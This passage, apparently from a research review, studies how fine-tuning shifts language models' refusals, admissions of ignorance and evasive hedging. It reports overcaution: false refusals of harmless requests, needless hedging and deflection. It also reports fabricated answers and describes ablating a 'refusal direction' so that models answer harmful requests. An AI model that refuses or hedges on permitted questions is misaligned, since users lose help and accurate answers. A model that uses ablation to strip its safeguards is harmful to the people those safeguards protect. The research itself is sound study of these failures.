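They compared it with the effect of neutral fine-tuning. These are the largest shifts they describe for Qwen3.5-9B:

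| Trait | Drift | Neutral fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to be sentient | +0.72 | +0.15 |
| Helps with harmful requests | +0.56 | +0.15 |
| Cares about the user | −0.99 | −0.34 |

The model drifted towards its base version. Traits generally rose most where the base model scored higher than the assistant, with a correlation of 0.88. Some of this correlation could come from scores moving towards the middle of the scale, but it was still 0.72 after the researchers allowed for that. Even a short round of fine-tuning seems to undo part of a model's assistant training.

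Drift from fine-tuning in general can hide an increase in caution. Suppose abstention training lowers harmful compliance by 0.3, while fine-tuning in general raises it by 0.56. The model will then look 0.26 more compliant than the original, although the abstention examples made it more cautious. With the smaller neutral shift of 0.15, it would look 0.15 less compliant, which is only half the effect of the abstention training.

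The neutral figure is probably the better baseline, because the drift average includes training on spitefulness, power-seeking and other unpleasant traits, which may themselves raise harmful compliance. But each model had only three neutral runs, and each trait run used a single random seed, so small differences between the two measures mean little.

The same caution applies to the cooperation result, since some of the 0.84 rise may come from fine-tuning itself and not from cooperation. The 0.84 figure covers the three models together, while the 0.56 drift is for Qwen3.5-9B alone, so subtracting one from the other wouldn't isolate the effect of cooperation.

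#### How much training it takes

Harmless data can cause larger shifts when training changes all the weights. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two assistants on ordinary instructions from Alpaca. They also tested versions that were first given extra training on about 10,000 refusals of harmful prompts. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that received an unsafe reply.

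| Model | Before | All weights, 100 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, extra refusals | 0.0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.3 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, extra refusals | 0.0 | 67.5 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

The two standard assistants became slightly safer after LoRA training on 100 examples, so drift doesn't always reduce refusals. Its effect depends on the method, the amount of data and the starting model. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that LoRA training on grade-school maths problems substantially weakened refusals in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

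Changing all the weights also damaged Llama's general ability. Its accuracy on MMLU fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples, so its loss of refusals was part of a wider decline. Qwen's accuracy fell by less than five points while unsafe replies rose by 56, so its result is less confounded by a general decline.

Guo and colleagues reversed the damage from 100 ordinary examples with only 10 safety examples, which brought unsafe replies back to zero. A few refusals in a training mixture might therefore only offset drift. The researchers tested the repaired models' knowledge and reasoning, but those tests are a poor guide to whether the models had begun refusing harmless requests.

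### Losing the ability to say "I don't know"

Ordinary fine-tuning can erase knowledge refusals too. In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) taught two assistants new facts from one of three sources: invented contracts, invented authors, or news from after the models' original training. They then asked 187 questions about things that don't exist, such as the rules of an imaginary sport. Both assistants had admitted ignorance on such questions before the fine-tuning.

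The table shows the percentage of replies in which Llama-3-8B still admitted ignorance afterwards. Human judges counted a reply only if the admission was clear and the reply referred to the question.

| Training method | Contracts | Authors | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all weights | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary, LoRA | 0.0 | 12.7 | 0.0 |
| R-Tuning | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Mixing in examples of abstention | 80.6 | 48.7 | 65.4 |
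| SEAT | 95.4 | 97.7 | 97.7 |

After training on the contracts, the model also invented answers about real events. When asked whose death Kevin Farrell had announced on April 21, 2025 (Pope Francis's), the original model replied that it wasn't aware of any such announcement. The version with all its weights retrained answered "The death of a 14-year-old boy", and the LoRA version named Ringo Starr.

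This is nearly the opposite of refusal-only training. Every example supplies an answer, so a model can fit the data by answering everything. The contracts are between companies with random names such as "Wnzatj SAS", so the model may have learned that strange names have answers. But training on real news had the same effect, so the odd names can't be the whole explanation.

SEAT, the researchers' own method, freezes 80% of the weights and adds a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on nearby questions:

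$$L = L_{\text{new facts}} + \gamma\,\text{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

For the second term, the researchers replace the name in each training example with an invented one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the trained model's next-word probabilities, $p_\theta$, have moved from the original model's, $p_0$, on that altered example, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The model learns the facts about one company while still abstaining on questions about similar ones. On the contracts, freezing weights alone preserved 80.6% of abstentions, the penalty alone preserved 63.0%, and the two together preserved 95.4%. The SEAT models also recalled 99.1% of well-known facts correctly, so they hadn't simply learned to abstain more.

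These losses make it harder to choose a neutral control for abstention training. Training on data in which every question is answered makes a model more likely to answer, so comparing an abstention-trained model with a copy trained on such data would overstate the spillover. A neutral dataset would need to preserve the original balance of answers and refusals.

Trying to restore lost abstention can go too far. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions, which made it less likely to admit ignorance. A further 60 updates on R-Tuning data largely restored this behavior in their tests on FalseQA, a dataset that includes questions with false premises.

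Their published scores suggest that the recovery was far from selective. If half of the FalseQA questions are answerable, the scores imply that R-Tuning raised refusals of unanswerable questions from about 50% to 86%, and of answerable ones from about 26% to 65%. For the researchers' repair, which returns selected weights to their earlier values and adjusts them, the implied rates are about 89% and 71%. The comparison leaves out the original model, which may already have refused many answerable questions, so some of the increase could be a return to its earlier behavior.

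## What happens inside the model

Researchers have compared models' activations on refused and answered prompts to find out what causes a model to decline, and whether refusals made for different reasons share that cause. If they do, training one kind of refusal could strengthen the others.

### Finding a refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations at the end of the prompt, just before the reply. They then averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other:

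$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

Each combination of layer and token position gives a different candidate for $r$. The researchers kept the one that worked best on a second set of prompts, where it had to cause refusals when added, prevent them when removed, and otherwise change little.

Adding the direction $r$ to the activations at one layer made the models refuse harmless instructions. To remove the direction, the researchers scaled it to length one, written $\hat r$, and subtracted each activation's component along $\hat r$, as in concept ablation fine-tuning. The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but after the removal they refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers.

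With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the physical benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". This reason suggests the direction carries some notion of danger as well as the decision to refuse. The two groups of prompts differ in both, so subtracting one group's average activations from the other's can't separate the two.

The researchers also made the removal permanent by replacing each weight matrix $W$ that feeds into these activations with $W - \hat r\hat r^{\top}W$. The change to each matrix has rank one, so a rank-one LoRA could represent it. A small change to the weights can therefore alter refusals on every subject. This makes spillover from narrow training plausible, although it doesn't show that training finds such a change.

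### Many directions with similar effects

Joad and colleagues repeated the subtraction for 11 sets of prompts covering different kinds of refusal. The sets included hate speech, crime, professional advice, incomplete questions, tasks beyond the model's abilities, and harmless prompts that the model wrongly refuses. In Gemma-2-9B, the resulting directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. Directions for harmful content were closer to one another than to those for missing information or missing abilities.

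Adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. On the researchers' balanced test set, where correct and false refusals both start at 50%, every direction raised Gemma's correct refusals to at least 92% and its false ones to at least 93%. Those figures are weak evidence of a common trade-off, because any direction will look unselective once the model refuses nearly everything. A milder result in Llama-3-8B is more informative. The direction for incomplete questions raised that model's correct refusals from 50% to 65% and its false ones from 50% to 70%. The researchers report the same pattern across a range of strengths.

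The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused. One direction made it stress that it wasn't human, another produced short expressions of confusion, and others led to moral judgements or professional disclaimers.

The results of removing directions are harder to interpret. According to the paper's text, removing the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals of harmful requests but left 30% to 50% of refusals on other grounds. Yet in its table of results on a combined test set, removing the general safety direction made the models answer only 2% to 14% of the prompts they had refused, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal made them answer 70% to 87%. Both results suggest that refusals share a component that the safety direction only partly captures.

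The researchers looked for that common part by splitting the activations of Gemma and a Llama model into thousands of features. A small group of features was active across many kinds of refusal, and a larger group was active in only one or a few kinds. Adding the average direction of ten refusal features made the models refuse much more often, while adding random features had a much weaker effect.

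Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, tracked how safety fine-tuning shifted the activations of Llama 3 8B. They found a similar structure, with one dominant direction that governed refusal and several smaller ones for distinct features. Tucker and Leon (2026), in *Domain-Specificity of Refusal Representations in Large Language Models*, compared refusal directions across fields of knowledge and concluded that the direction is universal. Shared features like these would explain why Kasliwal and colleagues found that strengthening refusals of crime also strengthened refusals of legal questions.

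### Harm and missing knowledge

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, by Joad and colleagues, directly compares questions beyond the model's knowledge with harmful requests, using 213 matched sets of four prompts. In one set, the user asks how to find the phone number of a character in a novel that doesn't exist, a named woman in the user's building, the Library of Congress, or the building's management office. A model should decline the first because there is no number to find, decline the second to protect the woman's privacy, and answer the other two.

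The researchers tested Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, plus a copy of each trained on both kinds of refusal. They kept only the 213 of 269 sets in which all six models refused and answered as intended. For each model they computed a knowledge direction and a safety direction, subtracting the activations on the matched answerable prompts for both.

The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike, which was between a quarter and halfway through the network. Training on both kinds of refusal slightly lowered the similarity in all three models, with the largest drop in Llama, from 0.79 to 0.75.

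The paper also reports that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction, scaled to length one, lies along the midpoint between them. This isn't additional evidence. If two vectors of length one have a cosine similarity of $c$, each has a component of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

along their midpoint, which is 0.94 when $c$ is 0.75.

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) found much less overlap. The researchers paired questions about real things with the same questions about invented ones, and harmful instructions with harmless versions. In Qwen3-4B, the resulting knowledge and safety directions had a similarity of only 0.19. That is still well above chance, since the similarity between two random directions in a space of that size is usually within a few hundredths of zero. The overlap also affected the model's answers. When the researchers subtracted the safety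 direction, the model stopped admitting that it didn't recognize a made-up film character and named an invented actress who supposedly played her.

Aaliyan, in *Two Refusals or One?*, found an average similarity of 0.05 between the directions for safety refusals and for abstention across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the safety direction cut safety refusals from 98% to 16%, but the model still declined 88% of the questions it couldn't answer, compared with 82% before, a difference within the margin of error. This is the clearest evidence that a model can lose most of one kind of refusal and keep the other.

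Differences in the prompts probably explain part of the disagreement. The 213 sets contain only prompts that every model refused, so both directions include whatever distinguishes refusing from answering. Itai and colleagues didn't select prompts this way, and their model tried to answer some questions about invented things. Their knowledge direction may therefore mostly reflect the difference between familiar and invented names.

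The matched prompts could also have raised the similarity. In the phone-number example, both answerable versions replace a person with an institution, so both directions may include that change. The researchers ruled out shared sentence templates as an explanation, but that check wouldn't detect this problem. However, they found a similarity of 0.76 in a newer Qwen model on 125 sets based on XSTest, so the result doesn't depend entirely on the original prompts.

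### A shared decision with separate reasons

Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't show an asymmetric relationship between safety refusals and knowledge refusals. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* therefore uses probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. The researchers trained one probe to tell safety refusals from their answerable versions and tested it on knowledge refusals, then did the reverse with a second probe.

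| Probe trained on | Accuracy on the same kind | Accuracy on the other kind |
|---|---|---|
| Safety refusals | 82–86% | 80–86% |
| Knowledge refusals | 95–96% | 58–63% |

On tests where guessing would score 50%, the safety probe did about as well on knowledge refusals as on safety refusals, but the knowledge probe transferred poorly to safety refusals. The gap appeared in all six models and in two newer ones. It also appeared regardless of which kind of refusal the researchers trained first.

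One proposed explanation, called "commit-then-specify", is that the model first commits to refusing through a mechanism shared by safety and knowledge refusals, and later layers supply the reason. Safety refusals depend mostly on the shared mechanism, whereas knowledge refusals depend more on a later check of whether the question has a supported answer.

Some of the evidence comes from converting last-layer directions into the words they make more likely. The shared direction favoured "sorry" and "regret" over "yes" and "sure". The difference between the two kinds separated words like "presently" from words like "illegal" and "privacy". Adding either direction also made the models refuse both kinds of answerable prompt, with a strong effect in Llama and a weak one in Gemma. In one example, the part specific to each kind changed the reason the model gave.

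The order of events is less certain. The part specific to knowledge refusals stays near zero until the last layers, as the account predicts. But activations usually grow towards the end of a network, and the researchers didn't rescale them for this measurement, which could exaggerate the late jump. The difference in probe transfer also appears from the early layers onward, before the supposed commitment.

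### Familiar names and the default to decline

The model may decline factual questions by default. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), an Anthropic study summarized by Itai and colleagues, identified a "can't answer" circuit that makes the model decline unless features for familiar names suppress it. When these features suppress the circuit by mistake, the model makes up an answer. The Anthropic researchers could produce both refusals and made-up answers by intervening on the features.

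This suggests one way abstention training could cause over-abstention. Suppose the default has strength $b$, a name $x$ has familiarity $f(x)$, and the model declines whenever $b > f(x)$. If $b = 3$, the model answers questions about both Mozart, whose familiarity is 9, and a minor composer, whose familiarity is 4. If training on invented composers raises $b$ to 5, the model will also decline questions about the minor composer, including those it could answer correctly. Training could instead make the model better at recognizing invented names, in which case it would still answer questions about both real composers.

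To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could sort answerable questions by how well known their subjects are. If the default has become stronger, over-abstention should start with questions about obscure subjects. A weaker default would fit the results of Shen and colleagues, whose models learned facts about new names and then stopped admitting ignorance about things that don't exist.

### Overlap between weights

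Kasliwal and colleagues looked for a shared mechanism in the weights. Their selective method scored 126,976 output channels in Llama-3.1-8B by their contribution to refusing, and the researchers compared the top 20% for each of five harm categories. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of channels in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

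The index averaged 0.571 across the ten pairs of categories, from 0.540 for hate and legal opinions to 0.609 for health and legal opinions. At the average, two categories share about 18,500 of their 25,395 channels, or 73%. Two random sets of that size would share about 5,100, for an index of 0.11.

The scoring may have inflated the overlap because it used the same stock refusals and agreements for every category. Channels that respond to the wording "I must politely decline" could score highly in all five. Many of the selected channels were in the first few layers or the last one, layers that might handle wording of any kind. A useful control would be to repeat the procedure with two kinds of opening unrelated to refusal, such as formal and informal greetings, and compare the channels it selects with the refusal channels.

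### False refusals depend on the task

Some false refusals may come from a different mechanism than correct ones. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, gave Llama-3.1-8B ordinary tasks involving alarming text, such as translating a question about making chlorine gas. They computed an over-refusal direction by comparing the tasks the model wrongly refused with those it completed. This direction had a similarity of only 0.41 with the direction for harmful requests.

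Activations for wrongly refused translations were close to those for completed translations, and the small difference between them pointed in a different direction than it did for other tasks, such as sentiment analysis. Removing the general refusal direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20% but reduced false refusals by less. Using a separate direction for each task eliminated false refusals and preserved more of the correct ones.

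The researchers also trained probes to distinguish false refusals from correct ones, and the probes were almost perfectly accurate from the first layer. The researchers warn that the probes may have picked up superficial differences, because the two groups of prompts came from different datasets. The same concern applies to any probe whose training prompts differ in more than the reason for refusing.

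If false refusals depend on the task, a model could refuse harmless translations after abstention training and still handle sentiment analysis normally. Correcting false refusals on one task would then not necessarily correct them on another.

### Does safety training spread further than knowledge training?

The commit-then-specify account implies that safety training should spill over into knowledge refusals more than the reverse. If safety refusals rely mainly on the shared mechanism, training more of them should strengthen that mechanism and make the model say "I don't know" more often. Training knowledge refusals could instead strengthen the later check for an answer, with less effect on how the model handles harmful requests.

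The similarity between the directions doesn't imply this. If training only pushed activations a distance $t$ along the safety direction, they would move $ct$ along the knowledge direction, where $c$ is the cosine similarity. An equal push along the knowledge direction would also move them $ct$ along the safety direction. With a similarity of 0.75, both distances would be $0.75t$.

The prediction therefore rests on the probe results, which have a simpler explanation. Every knowledge refusal in the 213 sets involves something invented or impossible to verify, so a probe can score well by detecting unfamiliar names. That cue doesn't help with a request about a real neighbour. The safety prompts have no such cue, so their probe may have learned something more general. The asymmetry would then come from the prompts, even if the model produced both kinds of refusal in the same way. A probe can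 also detect information that the model never uses.

Steering shows that adding a direction chosen by the experimenter can change the model's behaviour, but fine-tuning can reduce the loss through many other changes to the weights. The steering results also don't clearly support a one-way effect, since Itai and colleagues found that the knowledge direction changed safety refusals and the safety direction changed knowledge refusals.

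Training can also change the directions. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after assistant training. The direction separating true from false statements stayed much the same, but the refusal direction changed, and the earlier model's refusal direction worked poorly in the later model. A refusal direction found before abstention training may therefore be a poor guide to the effects of that training.

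#### What the training results show

The commit-then-specify study trained copies of models on knowledge refusals with CRaFT, on safety refusals with *FalseReject*, and on both in different orders. The purpose was to choose models for the study, not to test the account's implications for training. Each cell below gives percentages for Llama, Qwen and Gemma, rounded to whole numbers.

| Training | MMLU correct | TriviaQA correct | TriviaQA declined | Safe XSTest prompts refused | AdvBench refused |
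|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 / 69 / 71 | 63 / 45 / 68 | 17 / 25 / 12 | 26 / 35 / 83 | 21 / 12 / 57 |
| Knowledge only | 66 / 71 / 65 | 52 / 44 / 53 | 40 / 45 / 37 | 60 / 55 / 69 | 31 / 24 / 70 |
| Safety only | 57 / 67 / 57 | 49 / 39 / 45 | 32 / 40 / 42 | 12 / 20 / 80 | 65 / 55 / 70 |
| Knowledge, then safety | 62 / 70 / 70 | 57 / 45 / 67 | 30 / 44 / 24 | 15 / 18 / 32 | 69 / 64 / 73 |
| Safety, then knowledge | 47 / 61 / 60 | 42 / 41 / 44 | 50 / 44 / 45 | 75 / 66 / 84 | 95 / 95 / 92 |
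| Both mixed together | 55 / 64 / 62 | 38 / 40 / 43 | 48 / 41 / 41 | 16 / 22 / 36 | 71 / 62 / 65 |

Each kind of training increased the other kind of refusal. Safety training raised refusals of trivia questions by 15 points in Llama and Qwen and by 30 in Gemma. In Llama, this was almost entirely over-abstention, since correct answers fell by 14.6 points and wrong answers by only 0.6. Knowledge training raised refusals of harmful AdvBench requests by 10 to 13 points. It also raised refusals of safe XSTest prompts by 33 points in Llama and 20 in Qwen, but lowered them by 14 in Gemma.

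As predicted, safety training spilled over more than knowledge training in all three models when measured in percentage points. But it also had a much larger intended effect in Llama and Qwen. As a share of the intended effect, spillover from safety training was about 35% in Llama and 36% in Qwen, compared with 44% and 58% for knowledge training. Only Gemma still fits the prediction on this measure, so these results neither confirm the asymmetry nor rule it out.

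The comparison also lacked a neutral fine-tuning control. Training on *FalseReject* also teaches models to answer harmless prompts that sound dangerous, which would hide any over-refusal of such prompts caused by the safety refusals. The AdvBench figures look odd too, because the original Llama refused only 21% of those requests but all of XSTest's unsafe prompts.

The order of training had a larger effect than the choice of refusal. When safety training came first, Llama's accuracy fell from 63% to 47% on MMLU and from 66% to 35% on grade-school maths problems. With the order reversed, it scored 62% on MMLU and 67% on the maths problems. Qwen and Gemma also lost more of their general ability when safety training came first.

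The last round of training may simply have the most influence, which could account for the false refusals without the researchers' explanation that safety training suppresses answering in general. Knowledge training alone made Llama refuse 60% of safe XSTest prompts, and adding it after safety training gave 75%. Safety training alone gave 12%, and adding it after knowledge training gave 15%. The order of training doesn't explain the lower MMLU score, since knowledge training alone slightly raised Llama's score. The two rounds seem to have interacted in a way the experiment doesn't identify.

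#### A direct test

A direct test would train one copy of a model on refusals of harmful requests, a second on admissions of ignorance and a third on neutral data. The two refusal datasets would have the same number of refusals and answers, with prompts as closely matched as those in the 213 sets. Researchers would compare the first two copies at the points in training where the kind of refusal each was trained on had increased by the same amount, and measure how much more often each gave the other kind than the neutral copy did.

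Such tests would need new prompts, because the models already refused every prompt they should refuse in the 213 sets, so their refusal rate on those prompts cannot rise. The tests would also need harmless, answerable questions to distinguish a more cautious model from a more accurate one.

The researchers could test the proposed mechanism by repeating the safety training while using concept ablation to remove the shared direction. If the model learned to refuse harmful requests equally well and its rate of saying "I don't know" still rose by the same amount, the shared direction could not be the main cause of the spillover.

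## From refusal to hedging and evasiveness

A model can withhold an answer without refusing. If abstention training made a model vaguer, most experiments on spillover would have missed it, because they counted refusals. There is much less evidence on evasive answers than on refusals, and developers don't fully agree on which answers are evasive.

### What developers ask for

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, defines epistemic cowardice as "giving deliberately vague or non-committal answers to avoid controversy or to placate people" and treats it as a breach of honesty. It also calls for the model to be calibrated, conveying neither more nor less confidence than it has. By that standard, a needless "it depends" misleads the user about what the model knows.

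The model may keep an opinion to itself, or refuse part of a task without giving reasons, as long as it makes clear that it isn't helping. It may not present a watered-down answer as its best. A developer who follows this document should therefore worry more about that kind of answer than about an open refusal of the same question, even though a count of refusals would miss it.

Askell and colleagues ask for reticence in one area, contested political questions. By default, the model should discuss the arguments about subjects like abortion but not share its own opinion. But it should also share its "genuine assessments of hard moral dilemmas", and abortion is arguably one of those too. Where the document is unclear or contradicts itself, they want the model to follow the document's spirit.

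OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. In October 2026, the company announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganized the document around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that the model should avoid telling users whatever would please them. The model may take a side if a user asks it to, but its default is to be objective.

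The two companies therefore differ mainly on opinions. A user who asks for a view on abortion might get one under OpenAI's rules, while Anthropic's default is to withhold it. Neither company's norms allow vague answers about facts.

OpenAI already held this position in an earlier version of its Model Spec. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists that version's rules, which include taking an objective point of view, presenting positions from anywhere on a spectrum of opinion, and treating no topic as off limits outside the safety rules. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges the latest version similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice. He also sees a growing contrast between the Model Spec's rules for action and the emphasis on character in Anthropic's document.

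### Five replies to one question

Suppose a user asks whether coal or nuclear power kills more people per unit of electricity. The subject is politically charged, but the evidence strongly supports one answer.

| Type of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | Coal, by a wide margin, mostly through air pollution. |
| Calibrated answer | Coal, by a wide margin. Estimates of the eventual deaths from Chernobyl run from a few thousand to tens of thousands, but coal is far worse even if the high ones are right. |
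| Needlessly hedged answer | Both carry risks, and experts disagree about how to measure them. Some studies suggest that coal causes more deaths, but nuclear accidents can be very serious, so it depends on what you count. |
| Deflection | Countries have made very different choices about nuclear power. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while France still gets most of its electricity from them. |
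| Indirect refusal | A public health agency would be the best source for figures like these. |

The calibrated answer mentions a real uncertainty and makes clear that it doesn't change the conclusion, while the hedged answer leaves the user thinking the uncertainty might change it. The deflection and the indirect refusal contain no answer, but a keyword search for refusals would probably miss both.

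Whether a reply is evasive depends on the situation as well as the wording. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) marked sample replies as compliant or as violations, and the sentence "I recommend consulting professional guidance to ensure you handle this tool safely" appears in both groups. It is part of the compliant reply to someone who wants to use a chainsaw for the first time. It is a violation when a user on a video call asks whether they are chopping vegetables correctly, because the model can see that their grip is loose and should mention it.

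A model can also be evasive by asking a question. In another sample, the user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre and gives no sign of wanting to build one. OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model refuses or asks whether the user intends to build the bomb.

### Telling evasion from honest uncertainty

Anthropic's definition includes the word "deliberately", but nobody can tell from a reply what motivated it. A judge can instead compare how firmly the model commits to an answer with how firmly it should.

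One way is to use questions with known answers. The judge rates how much confidence each reply conveys, from 0% to 100%, and the researchers compare the average with the share of correct replies:

$$\text{hedging gap} = \text{accuracy} - \text{conveyed confidence}$$

A positive gap means that the model hedges more than its accuracy warrants, while a negative gap means that it is overconfident, which leads to high guessing rates. Suppose that before fine-tuning a model is right 90% of the time and conveys 88% confidence, and that afterward it conveys only 65%. If it is still right 90% of the time, the gap has grown from 2 points to 25 and the extra hedging is needless. If its accuracy has fallen to 66%, the gap is only 1 point and the hedging is warranted. Measuring confidence alone would not distinguish these two cases.

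Deflections contain no answer, so researchers can't score them for accuracy. They can instead make the model choose from a list, as Chen and colleagues did to look for hidden knowledge after unlearning. A model that deflects the question about coal but picks coal whenever it has to choose probably knew the answer.

Researchers can also test whether a model's hedging depends on the evidence by mixing questions with one-sided evidence and questions on which experts are split. A model that hedges equally on both isn't responding to the evidence. To test whether controversy causes the hedging, they can keep the evidence similar and vary how sensitive the subject is. For example, coal kills far more people than either nuclear power or natural gas for the same amount of electricity, but people rarely argue about the comparison with gas. If the model answers directly about gas but hedges about nuclear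 power, the controversy is a likely cause. One pair of questions proves little, since estimates of deaths from Chernobyl add some uncertainty to the nuclear comparison, but a few hundred pairs could reveal a pattern.

### What training on tone does to refusals

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real chatbot conversations in a warmer style with the same content, then fine-tuned five models on the result. The warm models were about 7 percentage points more likely to answer incorrectly than the original models. The researchers also trained "cold" versions of two models on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be brief and neutral.

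The table shows how many replies counted as refusals in the original and warm versions, with the cold version in brackets. Each version gave 14,000 replies per task, or 2,675 for conspiracy theories.

| Model | Medicine | Trivia | Common misconceptions | Conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | 633 → 50 (710) | 18 → 80 (30) | 184 → 66 (125) | 67 → 12 (6) |
| Llama-8B | 708 → 56 | 45 → 61 | 129 → 50 | 65 → 66 |
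| GPT-4o | 40 → 35 | 3 → 4 | 130 → 80 | 3 → 5 |
| Mistral-Small | 60 → 91 | 14 → 147 | 94 → 261 | 9 → 60 |
| Qwen-32B | 32 → 64 (20) | 7 → 93 (9) | 266 → 124 (171) | 1 → 23 (1) |

Warmth training made Mistral-Small refuse more on every task, while Llama-70B refused far less on medicine and more on trivia. Qwen-32B's total barely changed, from 306 to 304 refusals, because a fall on one task offset rises on the other three, so its overall refusal rate would hide these changes. Refusal rates were low, though, reaching only about 5% of replies at most.

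The cold versions help separate the effect of tone from that of fine-tuning in general. Refusals of trivia questions rose sharply in the two warm models but only slightly in their cold counterparts, so the warm tone is the likely cause. On common misconceptions, refusals fell in both versions, so something the two kinds of training shared probably accounts for part of the drop. Ibrahim and colleagues sampled their conversations evenly from six categories, one of which was refusals and apologies, so both kinds of training included refusals and the experiment doesn't test tone alone.

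The counts also include replies that aren't refusals, because the researchers searched for phrases such as "I can't" and "as an AI". A sympathetic "I can't imagine how hard this has been" would count as a refusal, which may have inflated the figures for warm models. A reply that began "I cannot diagnose you" and then suggested a diagnosis would count too, so part of the drop in medical refusals may come from models leaving out this disclaimer. The search also missed other hedges, as when the warm Qwen model suggested a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, then added that only a professional "can really make that call".

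One of the paper's sample replies comes close to epistemic cowardice. When a user asked whether Denver's airport is a secret headquarters with underground bunkers, the warm Llama-8B called the idea speculative, mentioned the lack of official confirmation and encouraged the user to keep exploring, but never said no. The samples include only warm models, so they don't show whether the original Llama would have been clearer.

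The error rates don't measure evasion either. The judge had to mark each reply correct or incorrect. Its instructions were to accept a reply if any part matched the right answer, and to reject one only if it endorsed the wrong answer or contradicted the right one. The hedged reply about coal would be marked correct, and the instructions wouldn't cover the deflection. On conspiracy theories, the researchers counted refusals as correct answers.

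### What causes evasive answers?

There are three separate claims: that models are sometimes evasive, that post-training (the training that turns a base model into an assistant, and any later fine-tuning) contributes to this, and that narrow abstention training is a cause.

#### Models are sometimes evasive

*No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence for this claim. It asked 16 older open models to adopt a persona, such as a person of a particular race or religion, and classify short texts. The models refused 14.7% of requests to rate how offensive a text was, but only 1.4% of requests to judge whether one sentence followed from another. Some replies were flat refusals. Others avoided the requested judgement by claiming to have no personal opinions, to lack context, or to find such judgements inappropriate.

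The study counts these replies together, so it doesn't show how common each excuse was. It searched for openings such as "I'm sorry" and would have missed vague replies without them. García-Ferrero and colleagues used a judge that also detected deflections, and found that an unsteered Chinese model withheld answers to a quarter of political questions.

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues report more refusals when the prompt left the reply format open than when it required a label. A multiple-choice test could therefore miss evasions that users would meet in ordinary conversation.

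#### Post-training contributes

The support for this claim is mostly indirect. The warmth experiment shows that fine-tuning changes how often a model declines, and the cold versions suggest that the style of the training replies matters. But the experiment didn't measure how vague the remaining answers were.

Refusal rates also change between generations of the same model family. On the offensiveness task, Llama 2 13B refused 87.4% of requests, while Llama 3.1 8B refused 6.1%. Google's rate rose instead, from 0.2% for Gemma 7B to 13.2% for Gemma 2 9B. Changes in post-training are a plausible explanation, but pretraining data also differs between generations, and these comparisons can't separate the two effects.

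Askell and colleagues list 13 kinds of overcautious behaviour they want their models to avoid, including "wishy-washy" replies, needless disclaimers and unrequested moralizing. Most of these can occur in a reply that answers the question. They also worry about training a model to always recommend professional help when emotional subjects come up, even when that doesn't serve the user. The model might come to see itself as caring more about covering itself than about the user's needs, and so become more cautious on other subjects too.

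This applies the persona explanation of emergent misalignment to caution. Askell and colleagues present it as a risk and give no experiment or measured rate of overcaution. According to Constantin, OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Model Spec, but this covers far more than hedging.

#### Narrow abstention training causes it

This claim has no direct evidence. None of the abstention experiments described above trained a model on refusals in one domain and then measured evasiveness in other domains separately from refusals. Hunter and colleagues measured certainty, but their main runs raised it.

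*Refuse without Refusal* comes closest, because its judge counted evasive and overcautious replies to harmless prompts as refusals. By that standard, training on reasons alone still led to far fewer false refusals than training on refusals with reasons, so evasive or overcautious replies hadn't simply replaced the refusals. However, the paper doesn't report evasive replies separately, so we can't tell how much evasion either kind of training caused.

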